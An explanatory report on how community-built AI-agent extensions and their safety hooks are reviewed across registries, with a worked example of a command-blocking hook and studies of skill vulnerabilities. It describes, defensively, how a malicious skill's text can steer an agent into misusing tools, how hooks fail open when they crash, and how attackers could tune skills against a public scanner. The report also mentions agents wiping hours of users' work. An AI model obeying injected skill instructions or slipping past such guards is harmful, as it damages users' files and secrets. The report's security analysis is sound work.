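# Who reviews safety-critical code in small community-built AI extensions

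## What these extensions do and who could check them

An extension is an add-on that changes what an AI application can do. Most of these applications are agents, programs in which a language model works through a task by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Well-known examples are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and change computer code. ComfyUI, a program for generating images, also takes extensions. The companies behind these programs write some of the extensions, and individuals or small groups write many of the others. Users install them from a registry (a catalogue such as ClawHub or the Comfy Registry) or directly from the author's repository, the public folder that holds a project's code and its history.

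Some of this code exists to stop an AI system from doing damage. A flaw in much of the rest could do damage, because that code runs with the user's permissions. In both cases, it matters whether anyone besides the author has read the code, and how closely.

### The kinds of extension and what each can reach

An agent skill is a folder with an instruction file named SKILL.md, which an agent loads when a task calls for it. Anthropic's *Agent Skills* defines it as a package of instructions, metadata and optional resources such as scripts and templates. The scripts may be in Python, Bash or JavaScript, and Red Hat's *Agent Skills* (2026) notes that they may need other people's packages to run. A script's access depends on where the agent runs. According to jc-aiwiki's *Agent Skills overview*, a personal summary of Anthropic's documentation, a skill has no network access when a developer uses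 it through Anthropic's programming interface, but in Claude Code it has the same access as any other program on the machine.

A skill without scripts can also be harmful. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* quotes Anthropic's warning that a malicious skill can direct Claude to use tools in ways that do not match the skill's stated purpose. This resembles prompt injection, in which text an AI reads makes it follow an attacker's instructions. Reviewers therefore have to read a skill's prose as carefully as its code.

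An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to an AI application through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for such connections. Some servers are reference implementations, sample code that shows how the standard works and is not meant for production use. A local server is an ordinary program on the user's computer. Datadog Security Labs' *Only the command-hook branch gets a second review* shows that once a Codex user accepts a project folder as trusted, a local MCP server named in the project's settings starts before the user types a first prompt. A hook in the same project has to go through a separate review.

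A hook is code that an agent application runs at a set moment, for example before each command. According to Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks*, Claude Code passes the hook a description of the action the agent is about to take. The hook exits with code 2 to block the action or 0 to raise no objection. If it exits with any other code and gives no valid structured answer, as a crashing script might, the action goes ahead on most events unless the user has configured the hook to block on failure. Anthropic warns that hooks run with the user's full permissions and can modify, delete or read any file the user's account can.

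These labels overlap. A plugin for Claude Code can bundle skills, hooks and MCP servers, and a single skill file can define hooks that stay active for the rest of the session after the agent uses the skill. Users who think they have installed only a set of instructions may also have installed a program that runs before every command.

Three more kinds of extension work differently. A custom node is a community-written Python module that ComfyUI loads into its own process, so the node can open any file or network connection that ComfyUI can. A wrapper is a program built around an existing model or tool, usually to make it easier to use. The user's text passes through the wrapper, and often so does the API key that the model's use is billed to. A fork is a copy of a project that other people develop separately from the original, called the upstream. It starts with the same access as the upstream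 but gets the upstream's later fixes only if someone copies them over.

### Safeguard code and privileged code

Two sample hooks in Anthropic's guide show the difference between safeguard code, which is meant to stop an AI system from doing harm, and privileged code, whose flaws could do harm because it can reach files, credentials or the network. The first hook is a safeguard. It blocks Claude from editing any file whose path matches a short list, which includes the .env file where programmers often keep passwords. The second hook runs a formatter on each file after Claude edits it. This hook is privileged but not a safeguard, because it formats code by executing a shell command with the user's full permissions.

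A flaw in the file guard causes damage indirectly, by letting the agent overwrite a file that the user believed was safe. The user may also have been watching less closely because the guard was there. A flaw in the formatter hook can cause damage even when the agent behaves correctly, because a script that mishandles an oddly named file can run the wrong command. Anthropic advises hook authors to quote shell variables and check file paths for this sort of reason. Both extensions count as safety-critical, and a reviewer has to check whether the guard covers what its users think it covers and whether the hook's privileged code can do anything it was never meant to do.

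Both questions apply to many extensions. For example, a hook that blocks dangerous commands has to inspect every command, and it runs with the user's own permissions.

### From the author to the user

When a developer fixes a bug in such a hook and publishes a new version, the first person who can check the change is that developer, who knows the code best but will often miss on rereading what they misunderstood while writing. If the project has a second maintainer (a person who accepts changes and publishes releases), that person can catch the mistake. On GitHub, which hosts much of this code, a contributor proposes a change as a pull request, and another person can question it before it is accepted. The next check is automated tests, which run the code on fixed inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They are good at catching known mistakes that return, but poor at finding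 mistakes nobody imagined.

The release then reaches a registry, whose operators set their own conditions for publication. They or others may run a scanner, a program that examines an extension and reports suspected flaws or malice. Scanners are judged by their precision, which is the share of their flags that are right, and their recall, which is the share of the real problems that they flag. If 20 of 1,000 extensions are malicious and a scanner flags 50, including 15 of the malicious ones, its precision is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. It misses five malicious extensions and wrongly flags 35 others.

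Both numbers depend on what counts as a problem. Snyk's *claude-plugins-reference-2026* (2026), an automated audit by a security company, rates a reference skill as a medium risk, partly because the skill describes how to install plugins from public sources. The rating is a fair warning about exposure to other people's content, but very weak evidence that the skill is malicious or broken.

The user is the last person who can look before the code runs. According to Anthropic's *Discover plugins*, a Claude Code user sees a description at that point, and usually a list of the skills, hooks and servers that the plugin will add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, the list can be missing, with a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. Even a complete list only names the components, and nothing prompts the user to read their code. Automatic updates weaken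 this check further. They are off by default for third-party marketplaces, but a user who turns them on receives later versions without reviewing them first.

The laboratory whose product loads an extension decides much about how the extension is checked and when it can run. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Discover plugins* describes a community marketplace of third-party plugins that have passed the company's automated validation and safety screening. The catalogue ties each plugin to one exact version of its code. Anthropic also chooses when to ask for the user's consent. In an interactive session, Claude Code does not run hooks from settings files until the user has accepted the folder as trusted. In a scripted run, it shows no trust dialog and will run hooks from a repository the user has never trusted.

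### Review depth

Even with seven possible checkers, a change may get very little checking. Review depth means how much of the change someone examined, who they were, what skill they had and whether they ran the code. GitHub records the same approval whether a review was shallow or thorough. For example, one person might approve a 400-line change to a blocking hook after reading the summary and the first file. Another, who knows how command shells interpret text, might approve it after reading every line and trying the hook on a spare machine.

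Stars and downloads don't show that anyone has reviewed the code. People can star a project on GitHub without opening a single file, and a download means only that some machine fetched the package. On Socket's page for *cc-safe-setup*, another package of safety hooks, the author's description advertises more than 30,000 total installs and over 9,200 tests. Snyk's page for the same package shows 17 downloads a week, 29 stars, one maintainer and 79 open pull requests. The lifetime total and the weekly rate can both be accurate, but they give quite different impressions of the project. The 79 open pull requests are probably better evidence about review than any of the other numbers.

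A passed scan means only that one scanner, with the rules it had that day, matched nothing in one version of the extension. Nobody can tell how reassuring that is without knowing the scanner's recall.

### A worked example: CC Safety Net

CC Safety Net is a hook that stops coding agents from running destructive commands. Its author, who goes by kenryu42, created the repository on 25 December 2025 and traces the idea to incidents in which an agent wiped out hours of work. According to *cc-safety-net* (kenryu, 2026), the package's page in the catalogue for the Pi coding agent, the November version blocks commands that discard unsaved changes, overwrite a shared project history or delete important folders. It also blocks access to secrets such as SSH keys and .env files. The author says that the tool "is not a sandbox" and that it neither contains processes nor watches network traffic.

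Monthly downloads shown on kenryu's page in the same catalogue rose from 6,896 in June 2026 to 148,200 in November, about 21 times as many. These figures don't measure the number of users. Pi installs the package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, where one person with several machines, or an automated build that starts afresh each time, can account for many downloads. Some of the growth may also be existing users switching to an installation route that npm counts. In June, the instructions had Claude Code users install the hook from the author's own marketplace; by November, the standard route for every supported agent was a command that fetches the latest version from npm. Stars rose far more slowly, from 1,294 at the end of April to about 1,450 in late August.

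Whatever the true number of users, there is little public evidence of checking at the second step. Socket's and Snyk's *cc-safety-net* pages each list one maintainer. Other people have contributed code. The tracker beam counts three contributors in *kenryu42/claude-code-safety-net*, its profile of the project under an earlier name, and seven in a later profile, *kenryu42/cc-safety-net*. But contributing code is not the same as reviewing it, and someone who fixed a spelling mistake counts the same as someone who rewrote the command analysis.

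Snyk also found no pull request activity in the month before its August snapshot, though eight versions came out between the 10th and the 20th. If that is right, the changes skipped the step at which a second person would normally comment. But the finding may be wrong, because Snyk's page also lists zero contributors and dates the last commit (the last recorded change to the code) to a month earlier, which is hard to reconcile with the new releases.

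The evidence of testing is better. The front page of kenryu42's *CC Safety Net* repository shows 646 commits and badges for automated tests and for coverage, the share of the code that the tests execute. The tool has a self-test that runs sample commands to confirm that blocking works, and anyone who writes a custom rule must supply at least one example that the rule should block. All of this shows that kenryu42 takes testing seriously, but not whether the tests cover the right cases, since in a project with one maintainer the same person usually decides both what the code should do and what the tests should expect.

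Claude Code Safety Net had six open issues in April, according to its entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, and three in August. So few open issues can mean that problems are fixed quickly or that few people are looking for them. Snyk, a security scanner, reports no known vulnerabilities and gives the project a health score of 76 out of 100, based on factors such as release frequency and popularity. An outside audit is not easy to find, though one may exist.

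The remaining possible reviewers are the user and the laboratories. Pi's catalogue carries a standard warning that packages can execute code and that users should review the source first. For this package, users would have had to review 2.1 megabytes in November, up from 868 kilobytes in June. Codex asks the user to mark the hook as trusted. The author's marketplace for Claude Code is separate from Anthropic's screened community marketplace.

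The way the tool handles broken configuration files illustrates what deep review would involve. In April, if a user's file of custom rules contained an error, the tool silently ignored the file and applied only its built-in rules. In version 1.0.1, an invalid rule file kept commands blocked until the user repaired it. By version 2.7.10, in November, a broken settings file made the tool fall back to safe defaults so that the agent could keep working. Each choice is defensible. The first and third keep people working but may drop a protection that someone added on purpose, while the second protects them but stops their work. A reviewer would want to know which behaviour users expect and whether the code delivers it, and would have to check again after each change. Meanwhile, the number of agents the tool supports grew from five to seven and then to thirteen.

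When a check fails, the remaining protection is that someone notices the flaw and reports it. Coordinated disclosure means reporting it privately and giving the maintainer time to fix it before publication. *Handling vulnerability reports recipe card* (2026), from the open-source body Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), gives smaller projects a short procedure: publish an address for reports, establish whether a report describes a real vulnerability or an ordinary bug, then release the fix together with a CVE, a public identifier for a known vulnerability. The finder may want to publish an advisory the same day, which OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* describes as common. The CNCF card excludes security-critical projects, so it doesn't cover CC Safety Net, although that project's team is small.

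The project's own reporting rules follow the line between safeguard and privileged code quite closely. CC Safety Net's *Security Policy* treats a failure to stop a destructive command as a bug, to be reported in a public issue. It treats harm done by the tool itself, such as leaking a secret or writing outside its own folder, as a vulnerability, to be reported in a private message, and promises a first reply within seven days. The stated reason is that an attacker who controls the agent can already issue any command, so publishing a gap gives the attacker no new ability and gets the gap closed sooner. This is persuasive for accidents, which prompted the tool, because an agent that makes a mistake isn't acting on published gaps. It is weaker for deliberate attacks, because an attacker gains something from knowing which gap is open.

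If, under this policy, people report failures to block as ordinary bugs in public issues, those failures will seldom receive a CVE or enter a vulnerability database. Snyk could therefore list no known vulnerabilities even if the safeguard had failed many times.

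## What registries require before publication

Registry operators can examine an extension before anyone installs it, so in principle they could catch a blocking hook that fails to block. But their published rules are mostly meant to catch malicious code, and the rules vary widely on what happens at first upload, at each update and after a complaint.

### The Comfy Registry

The operators of the Comfy Registry, which distributes custom nodes for ComfyUI, ban three coding practices, including the use of eval and exec, two Python functions that run text as code. If a node passes a formula typed by the user, such as "width * 2", to eval, it will also run a malicious command entered in place of the formula. People share ComfyUI workflows as files, so a stranger can share one that contains such a command. This is one of the few registry rules aimed at honest mistakes, since the node's author may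 have meant no harm.

Nodes also may not install packages while they are running. Authors used to do this with pip, Python's installer, because ComfyUI had no easy way to add the other software a node needs. A manager that comes with the desktop program now installs that software. ComfyUI (2025) also gave a security reason when it announced the bans: if every node lists its packages in one place, the registry's staff can see what it depends on and trace a compromised package. A node that fetches packages at run time can bring in code that nobody has scanned.

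The third ban covers obfuscated code, which its author has made hard to read. ComfyUI bans it on the grounds that nobody can review it and that it is likely to be malicious.

A node that reads a user's SSH key and sends it to a website with ordinary Python calls breaks none of these bans. It does break the registry's general rule against malicious behaviour, but the registry can enforce that rule only if someone notices. ComfyUI promises to scan all nodes with a scanner that combines AI with static analysis, which examines code without running it. The company keeps the scanner's code private. Alerts used to go to a private channel, but in January 2025 ComfyUI said it would post them in a public Discord channel, where volunteers could provide a second check. Volunteers there see only what the scanner flagged. ComfyUI didn't say in the announcement how many people had to look at a flag, or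 whether their opinion would bind the registry.

The checks can come after publication. According to ComfyUI's *Upscaler-4K Malicious Node Pack Post Mortem*, users had downloaded two malicious packs 790 times before a scanner flag and a manual review led the registry's team to ban them.

ComfyUI also planned to verify authors and mark their nodes, but left the details for later. Its published standards don't require verification, and it is unclear whether the company has verified anyone. The plan affected the ban on obfuscation because, in January 2025, ComfyUI intended to block obfuscated code only in verified nodes and to send other authors a warning.

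### ClawHub's sequence

ClawHub is the registry for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with broad access to the user's machine. In early February 2026, after researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub, OpenClaw's developers acknowledged they could not review uploads in time, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026).

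OpenClaw responded by sending every skill to VirusTotal, a service that collects verdicts from many antivirus engines and also has a language model describe what the files do. The first scan ran only after the skill was public. If the language model judged a skill benign, ClawHub approved it automatically. ClawHub left suspicious skills up with a warning and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned all active skills daily.

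By 31 May, ClawHub was scanning skills before publishing them. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that begins with three scanners. A static analyser looks for patterns in code and text, such as exposed passwords or installation from untrusted places. VirusTotal checks the bundled files against about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. NVIDIA's SkillSpector examines the skill's instructions and declared abilities, and issues advisory findings, for example that a skill requests more access than it needs. The scanners rarely flag the same skills, so ClawHub doesn't base its decision on any one of them alone.

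ClawScan, the registry's own system, then passes the three results to a language model, along with information about the skill's origin and moderation history, and the model classifies the skill as clean, suspicious or malicious. In the May snapshot, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 produced 99.6% of the verdicts. Of 67,453 skills, the models classified 25,504 as suspicious and 206 as malicious. The system reported high confidence in 87.1% of cases, but this is a model's rating of its own work. Koc and colleagues caution that the verdicts are not human findings, and they see a risk of circularity because SkillSpector's method also relies partly on a language model.

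After the verdict, ClawHub produces a skill card, a document describing the skill's origin and risks. The last step in the design was signing, which was only a proposal in May. A signature would let the user's machine confirm that the skill it received is the one ClawHub examined.

In the July version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the static analyser's findings no longer have their own public section. Users see an audit status, such as Pass, Review or Malicious, and a separate risk level for how much power the skill has. A skill that publishes posts from the user's account can be rated Review and Medium even if nothing is wrong with it. OpenClaw doesn't mention skill cards or signing in this version. In another version of the page, OpenClaw also lists findings from a tool called A.I.G among the audit's inputs.

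In February, a favorable assessment from VirusTotal's model was enough on its own for approval. OpenClaw now treats that assessment as advisory and keeps new uploads pending until its own language-model review finishes, according to a moderation document in ClawHub's repository.

OpenClaw has also released ClawScan as a public tool, with the registry's production settings. Researchers can reproduce and criticise its verdicts, which they can't do with ComfyUI's private scanner. An attacker can also test a skill with ClawScan and rewrite it until it passes.

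Some of ClawHub's content rules make review possible. OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage* bans obfuscated installation commands and skills that fetch and run the newest version of an npm package without a clear way to review it. A skill that always fetches the newest version may later run code that the scanners never checked.

After publication, any signed-in user can report a skill for malice, misleading descriptions or undeclared permissions. Staff can hide or remove the skill and ban its publisher, who can appeal. But OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* tells users to take vulnerabilities in a skill's own code to the publisher instead of reporting them. A user who finds that a command-blocking skill lets a dangerous command through would probably have to go to the publisher too, and the listing could keep its Pass.

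ClawHub's audit checks whether a skill's description matches its content, so it might catch a guard that plainly doesn't do what its author claims. It would probably miss a subtler failure, because none of the three scanners fully observes what a skill does when it runs, and no step tests whether a forbidden command can get past the guard.

### Catalogues that leave review to others

Some catalogues list skills without requiring a good audit result. The catalogue skills.sh shows the results of audits by outside companies beside its entries and leaves users to judge any warnings. Snyk's *comfy-registry* (2026) and Gen Agent Trust Hub's *comfy-nodes* (2026) are both labelled Warn, but the catalogue still lists the skills they cover. Snyk was concerned that the skill it audited has an agent read descriptions written by strangers. Gen was concerned partly because the skill it audited links to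 repositories outside a list of trusted organisations.

The official MCP Registry is even more permissive. It stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them, while package registries such as npm host the code. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that don't work at all, but not buggy servers or servers with security vulnerabilities. For closer checks, they rely on package registries and on other catalogues that reuse the registry's data. When they remove a server, they mark it as deleted but leave its description available, and each of those catalogues decides whether to drop it.

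The Model Context Protocol registry is stricter about names. It requires publishers to prove that they control a GitHub account or web domain before they use its name. It also doesn't let them change a version's description after it is published. This prevents quiet changes to the entry, but not to code on a remote server that the entry points to.

### The laboratories' directories and the VS Code marketplace

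Anthropic has one directory for plugins and another for connectors, its name for MCP servers that people connect to Claude. As of December 2026, Anthropic scans every new version of a listed plugin. Some findings put the version on hold until an Anthropic reviewer has read it. By default, a version that passes every check also waits for a reviewer to publish it, but Anthropic doesn't say whether that reviewer reads the code. Anthropic can waive this step for a plugin, so that later versions that pass are published automatically. The person submitting a plugin must have write access to its GitHub repository, which shows that they control the code but doesn't verify their identity.

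Connectors get less attention after they are listed. Anthropic's *Connector verification* distinguishes Verified connectors, which the company has reviewed for quality and security, from Community connectors, which have only passed automated checks. Both run on the developer's own server, and the developer can change the tools at any time. According to *Manage your listing after publishing*, Anthropic schedules no re-review after such a change, so a Verified mark may refer to code that the developer has since replaced. Publishers need a Team or Enterprise organisation to submit a connector, but Anthropic's *Connectors directory* requires no proof that they own the server's domain. In its 2025 terms, Anthropic reserved the right to remove a server at any time for any reason.

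OpenAI requires more before publication. Its *Upload and submit your plugin* requires publishers to verify an individual or business identity, and a review team examines each plugin after the automated checks. For a plugin with an MCP server, the developer supplies a working test account, five requests that should succeed and three on which the plugin should not act. Reviewers can then run the software, which is more than most registries offer. But the developer writes the tests, so they will mostly cover problems the developer had already thought of. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* also promises less, stating only that the company "may perform automated scans or manual reviews".

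After publication, OpenAI scans each server daily and compares its tools' descriptions with the approved ones. A changed description must pass automated checks before users get it. OpenAI keeps a copy of the description but not of the server's code, so a developer can change what a tool does without a new review if the description stays the same.

OpenAI does not accept plugins that contain lifecycle hooks, and tells developers to have users install the hooks manually. This keeps powerful code out of the directory, but it also excludes safeguards like the one CC Safety Net provides. A Codex user who wants a hook that blocks dangerous commands has to get it from a source OpenAI doesn't review.

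The marketplace for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, is older than any of these and has faced the same problem, because its extensions can do anything the editor can. Microsoft says in *Extension runtime security* that it scans every new extension and update with several antivirus engines before release. It also runs extensions in an isolated virtual machine to watch their behaviour, and it can make users' editors uninstall any extension it confirms is malicious. Since June 2026 the editor has also waited two hours before installing automatic updates, according to The Hacker News' *Visual Studio Code*.

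People review only some of the extensions. According to Microsoft's *Security and Trust in Visual Studio Marketplace* (2025), security staff review packages that users report or that later scans and the virtual machine flag. In roughly the first five months of 2025, Microsoft reviewed 136 extensions for malicious code and removed 110. Most of the 136 were presumably already under suspicion, so the high removal rate can't be used to estimate how many malicious extensions went unreviewed.

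| Registry | Human review | Review of updates | Identity checks | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComfyUI's Comfy Registry | Staff and volunteers check scanner flags | Automated scan; bans apply to new code | Author verification planned in 2025, present state unclear | Staff ban the node |
| OpenClaw's ClawHub | Staff, mainly after reports, holds and appeals | Automated audit of each release | Staff settle disputes over names | Staff hide or remove the listing; publisher can appeal |
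| Model Context Protocol's official registry | Little or none | No scan of server code | Control of a GitHub account or domain | Entry marked deleted, description still available |
| Anthropic's plugin directory | Reviewer reads held versions and by default publishes each one | Scan of every version | Write access to the repository | After delisting, updates stop and installed copies may go |
| Anthropic's connectors | Verified connectors only | No scheduled re-review | Team or Enterprise organisation, no domain proof | At Anthropic's discretion |
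| OpenAI's plugin directory | Review team | New review for changed skills; daily automated scan of server tools | Individual or business identity; server's domain | At OpenAI's discretion; publisher can appeal |
| Microsoft's VS Code marketplace | Flagged and reported extensions | Scan of every update | Optional badge for a proven domain and six months' good standing | Block list and forced uninstallation |

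### The advice to trust the source and audit the rest

The operators leave part of the checking to users. Anthropic tells people to install plugins only from developers they trust, since there are limits to what it can review. In a disclaimer in its community-plugin repository, it adds that it does not audit these plugins line by line and that users should review the source before installing. OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* says, "Install only content you understand and trust." The automated audit on ClawHub's *Safegraph* page concludes that the skill "needs human review before installation", but only the person about to install it is sure to see that warning.

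Users can reasonably rely on trust when they know a developer's record, but many small extensions come from people they have never heard of, and an identity badge doesn't show that its holder writes good code. Red Hat (2026) points out that installing a plugin also means trusting the developer's entire release pipeline. *Socket Firewall Now Blocks Malicious VS Code and Open VSX Extensions* (Tuckner, 2026) describes a malicious release of the VS Code extension Nx Console in May 2026. Even users who had trusted the extension for years would have been exposed.

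The user is supposed to audit everything else. Red Hat offers a guide to auditing a repository in five minutes. Reading all 2.1 megabytes of CC Safety Net in that time would require reading about 7,000 characters a second. An audit that short can cover how a project is run, but not what its code does. Reading the code properly also takes specialist knowledge, and the user would have to do it again for each release.

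A scanner reduces how much reviewers have to read, but they still have to check its findings. In *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, Alfred and Bob (2026) ran SkillSpector's static checks over the 107 skills, plugins and sets of configuration files that their team's agents load or might load. The scan took a little over five minutes and produced 276 findings rated high or critical. They then reviewed all 276 by hand, which would take about nine hours at two minutes each, and found nothing malicious. The scanner had even flagged their own security hooks, because the hooks contain the credential patterns they are meant to block.

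A team that runs agents professionally can follow this advice, but an illustrator who wants a new ComfyUI node almost certainly can't, so the advice shifts responsibility to the illustrator without adding any review.

### Open publication and gatekeeping

The practical argument for open publication is that there is too much to review. Spending ten minutes on each of the 67,453 skills in the May snapshot of ClawHub would take one person over 11,000 hours, or between five and six years of full-time work. The MCP Registry's maintainers cite limited capacity as a reason for leaving moderation to others.

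Review also makes honest developers wait. tantuc, working alone, built a travel connector in four days and then waited twenty days for Anthropic to approve it. A delay can make users less safe, because Anthropic's plugin directory keeps serving the last published version while a new one is on hold, even if the new one fixes a vulnerability.

The argument for gatekeeping is that removal often comes too late. Banning a malicious node doesn't undo the theft of passwords it has already copied. ComfyUI's January 2025 plan gave existing nodes up to three months to stop using eval and exec, and up to six to stop installing packages at run time. One reader commented on the announcement that the company should ban such nodes at once, because good developers would update quickly and nobody should be able to download dangerous code in the meantime. The objection is strong for nodes with known vulnerabilities,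 but immediately banning every node with an eval call would also have broken the workflows of people using harmless ones.

Open VSX, an independent registry of extensions for VS Code and similar editors, has moved in stages towards checking extensions before publication. The Eclipse Foundation's *Strengthening supply-chain security in Open VSX* describes a plan to quarantine suspicious uploads for review instead of publishing them immediately. According to The Hacker News (2026), the maintainers planned to spend February 2026 monitoring what the new checks flagged, without blocking anything, to reduce false alarms before enforcement began in March.

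ClawHub and Microsoft both hold uploads until an automated scan has finished. This is a small burden on developers, and I think the case for it is hard to rebut. Human review is expensive, but operators could limit it to what the scans flag. ClawHub had 25,710 suspicious and malicious skills in May, and one person spending ten minutes on each would need about two years to review them. A well-funded company could pay for that. But ten minutes allows only a shallow review, and this method would do little for safeguard code, because a safeguard with a gap in it doesn't look suspicious.

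### Where rules and practice part

ComfyUI presents its security standards as conditions for publishing, but it also says on the same page that it will start working to get nodes that violate those standards rewritten. The registry evidently contained such nodes when the company wrote this. Finding out how many remain would require scanning the registry's current contents.

OpenClaw's documents don't quite agree on whether a static scan alone can block a skill. According to its audit guide, static-scan results are background for the language model and never block an installation by themselves. According to the repository's moderation document, a malicious signature in the static scan immediately blocks the skill and hides everything else by the same publisher. One of the two documents may be out of date, but a publisher or user can't tell which rule the software applies.

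Microsoft promises a first response to reports within one business day. Checkmarx's *How we take down malicious Visual Studio Code extensions* describes a case in which Microsoft removed a malicious extension the day after it was reported, although the extension had by then been available for sixteen months. In November 2025, Microsoft at first ignored a researcher's report about an extension with ransomware functions, according to TechRadar.

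The rules are least clear about how thoroughly reviewers examine code. Microsoft specifies that security engineers examine flagged packages, but none of these operators sets a minimum review time or requires reviewers to read every file.

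## What repository studies show about authorship, upkeep and flaws

Registry rules are little guide to the quality of the listed code, so researchers have downloaded public skills and MCP servers in bulk and run analysis programs on them. Their data on who writes this code and how often it changes are fairly solid, but their estimates of how much of it is flawed range from a few per cent to 86%, mostly because teams define a flaw differently.

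### Who writes the code

For *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. Both marketplaces gather skills from public repositories without requiring a security review. The skills came from 5,326 authors, of whom 83.3% were individuals and the rest organisations. The median author had published three skills and had eight followers.

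An individual account may belong to someone whose employer reviews the work, and an organisation's account may have only one person behind it, so 83.3% is a rough guide to how many people are behind a skill. The median account was 8.5 years old, and only 11% were less than a year old. A user who looks up a skill's author will often find an experienced programmer with few followers, which isn't much to base trust on.

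MCP servers also tend to have small teams. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found a median of two contributors among 583 servers, the same as in earlier research on ordinary open-source software. *A Large-Scale Dataset of MCP Implementations on GitHub* (Toeppe, Barrak and Ksontini, 2026) found a median of four among 2,297 projects that use the protocol. But it excluded projects with no commits in the previous nine months, and its median project had 156 stars, so the higher figure describes busier and better-known software.

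### What counts as a vulnerability in a skill

Liu and colleagues removed duplicates, very short skills, non-English skills and skills whose repositories had disappeared, which left 31,132. They then looked for vulnerabilities with a system they call SkillScan. Its first stage combines pattern rules with LLM-Guard, an open-source set of filters, and it picked out 12,847 candidates. In the second stage, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, assessed each candidate. SkillScan flagged 8,126 skills in the end, or 26.1% of the 31,132.

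The word "vulnerability" covers three things here: malicious code, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and patterns that are merely risky. Liu and colleagues say that their method can't reliably tell these apart, but they do sort the flagged skills by severity:

- 5.2% of all skills had a high-severity pattern, such as obfuscated code or instructions hidden in a comment.
- 8.1% had nothing worse than a medium-severity pattern, such as running commands with administrator rights.
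- 12.8% had only low-severity patterns, such as depending on another package without fixing its version.

About half of the flagged skills had nothing worse than poor security habits. Even skills labeled high-severity aren't necessarily malicious. One pattern in that tier is reading stored credentials. Liu and colleagues give an example from a real skill, a function that reads an access token from a file, or from an environment variable if the file is missing. Nothing in the printed lines sends the token anywhere, and any skill that logs in to a service needs something similar.

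SkillScan flagged skills for security testing more often than any other kind, at 67.4% of those in a smaller categorised sample. Liu and colleagues read 60 of these flagged skills and judged that 68.3% were doing what a legitimate security tool has to do, which lowers the rate to about 21%. Scanners can also wrongly flag safeguards, as Alfred and Bob found when SkillSpector flagged their own security hooks.

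Liu and colleagues scanned skills by 4,530 authors, of whom 2,891 had at least one flagged skill. Widespread carelessness or broad criteria for flagging would explain this better than a small group of attackers.

### Correcting the 26.1% for scanner errors

To measure SkillScan's accuracy, two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand, spending 15 to 30 minutes on each. They found vulnerabilities in 63. SkillScan had caught 52 of these and wrongly flagged 8 of the other 137. Its precision was therefore 86.7% (52 of 60) and its recall was 82.5% (52 of 63).

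With these two numbers, anyone can estimate the true share of skills that fit the definition. Multiplying the flagged share by the precision removes the false alarms, and dividing by the recall adds back the skills that SkillScan missed:

26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

The calculation holds only if the 200 skills are representative of the rest. They weren't entirely, because half came from each marketplace while skills.rest supplied 64% of the full set. Precision also depends on how common the problem is, since a larger share of the scanner's flags will be wrong when most skills are sound. Liu and colleagues avoid this second difficulty by using specificity, the share of sound skills that the scanner doesn't flag (129 out of 137, or 94.2%). Their formula gives 26.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 23.1% to 30.2%.

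The two corrected figures are close to each other and to the original because the missed skills and false alarms nearly cancel out. The breadth of the definition is a bigger problem than scanner error. The figures measure the share of skills that match one of 14 patterns, and correcting for scanner error cannot show what share would harm a user.

Liu and colleagues report running 25 skills in isolated containers in a pilot, where 18 behaved as maliciously as SkillScan had predicted. They chose the 25 from the most severe and most certain cases, so the result can't be extended to the other flagged skills. Elsewhere in the paper, they state that they executed no potentially malicious skills, which is hard to reconcile with the pilot.

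### How often skills change

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied 84,200 skills in 7,776 GitHub repositories for *How Agent Skills Evolve*, using data from September 2025 to April 2026. They found that 58.5% of the skills had changed fewer than five times since creation, and only 4% more than 20 times. Changes came in bursts, with 83.1% made within a week of the previous one. Many authors seem to adjust a skill soon after writing it and then leave it alone.

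Actual upkeep is probably even lower, because Huang and colleagues kept only repositories with more than three stars and more than three pushes (uploads of new commits), and only skills with more than three commits. These filters excluded any skill that its author published and never changed. Of the skills they had collected, 35.7% had fewer than two valid commits, which means nobody had substantially changed them since the first version.

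A skill that rarely changes isn't necessarily neglected, since a short set of instructions for a stable task may not need any changes. Every change could also introduce a mistake. Liu and colleagues found flaws in 41.4% of skills with a commit in the previous 90 days and 43.7% of the rest, a difference that could easily be chance. Both rates are well above the overall rate of 26.1%, so the comparison can't have covered all 31,132 skills, although they present it that way. It still gives no reason to treat a recent update as a sign of safety.

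Huang and colleagues also found that only 35.2% of the skills include verification steps, which tell the agent to check its own result, for example by running a program's tests after editing it. Just under half (49.6%) explain what to do when something fails. A language model labelled the text, and its labels matched human labels for about 88% of the text blocks in a sample. The figures describe what skills tell agents to do, and a skill may lack verification steps even if its author tested it carefully.

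### Changes meant to improve security

To study why skills change, Huang and colleagues narrowed the sample to 5,628 skills that had more than ten commits and were in repositories with more than 40 stars. The language model labelled 1,156 commits as security improvements, and the researchers kept 876 after checking them by hand. They then ran two scanners, from Cisco and Snyk, on each skill before and after the commit and counted the findings rated high or critical.

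| Scanner | Fewer serious findings | Same number | More serious findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | 133 (15.2%) | 633 (72.3%) | 110 (12.5%) |
| Snyk | 95 (10.8%) | 717 (81.8%) | 64 (7.3%) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that there is a gap between what developers intend and what they achieve. The numbers support the narrower claim that most of these commits made no difference the scanners could detect.

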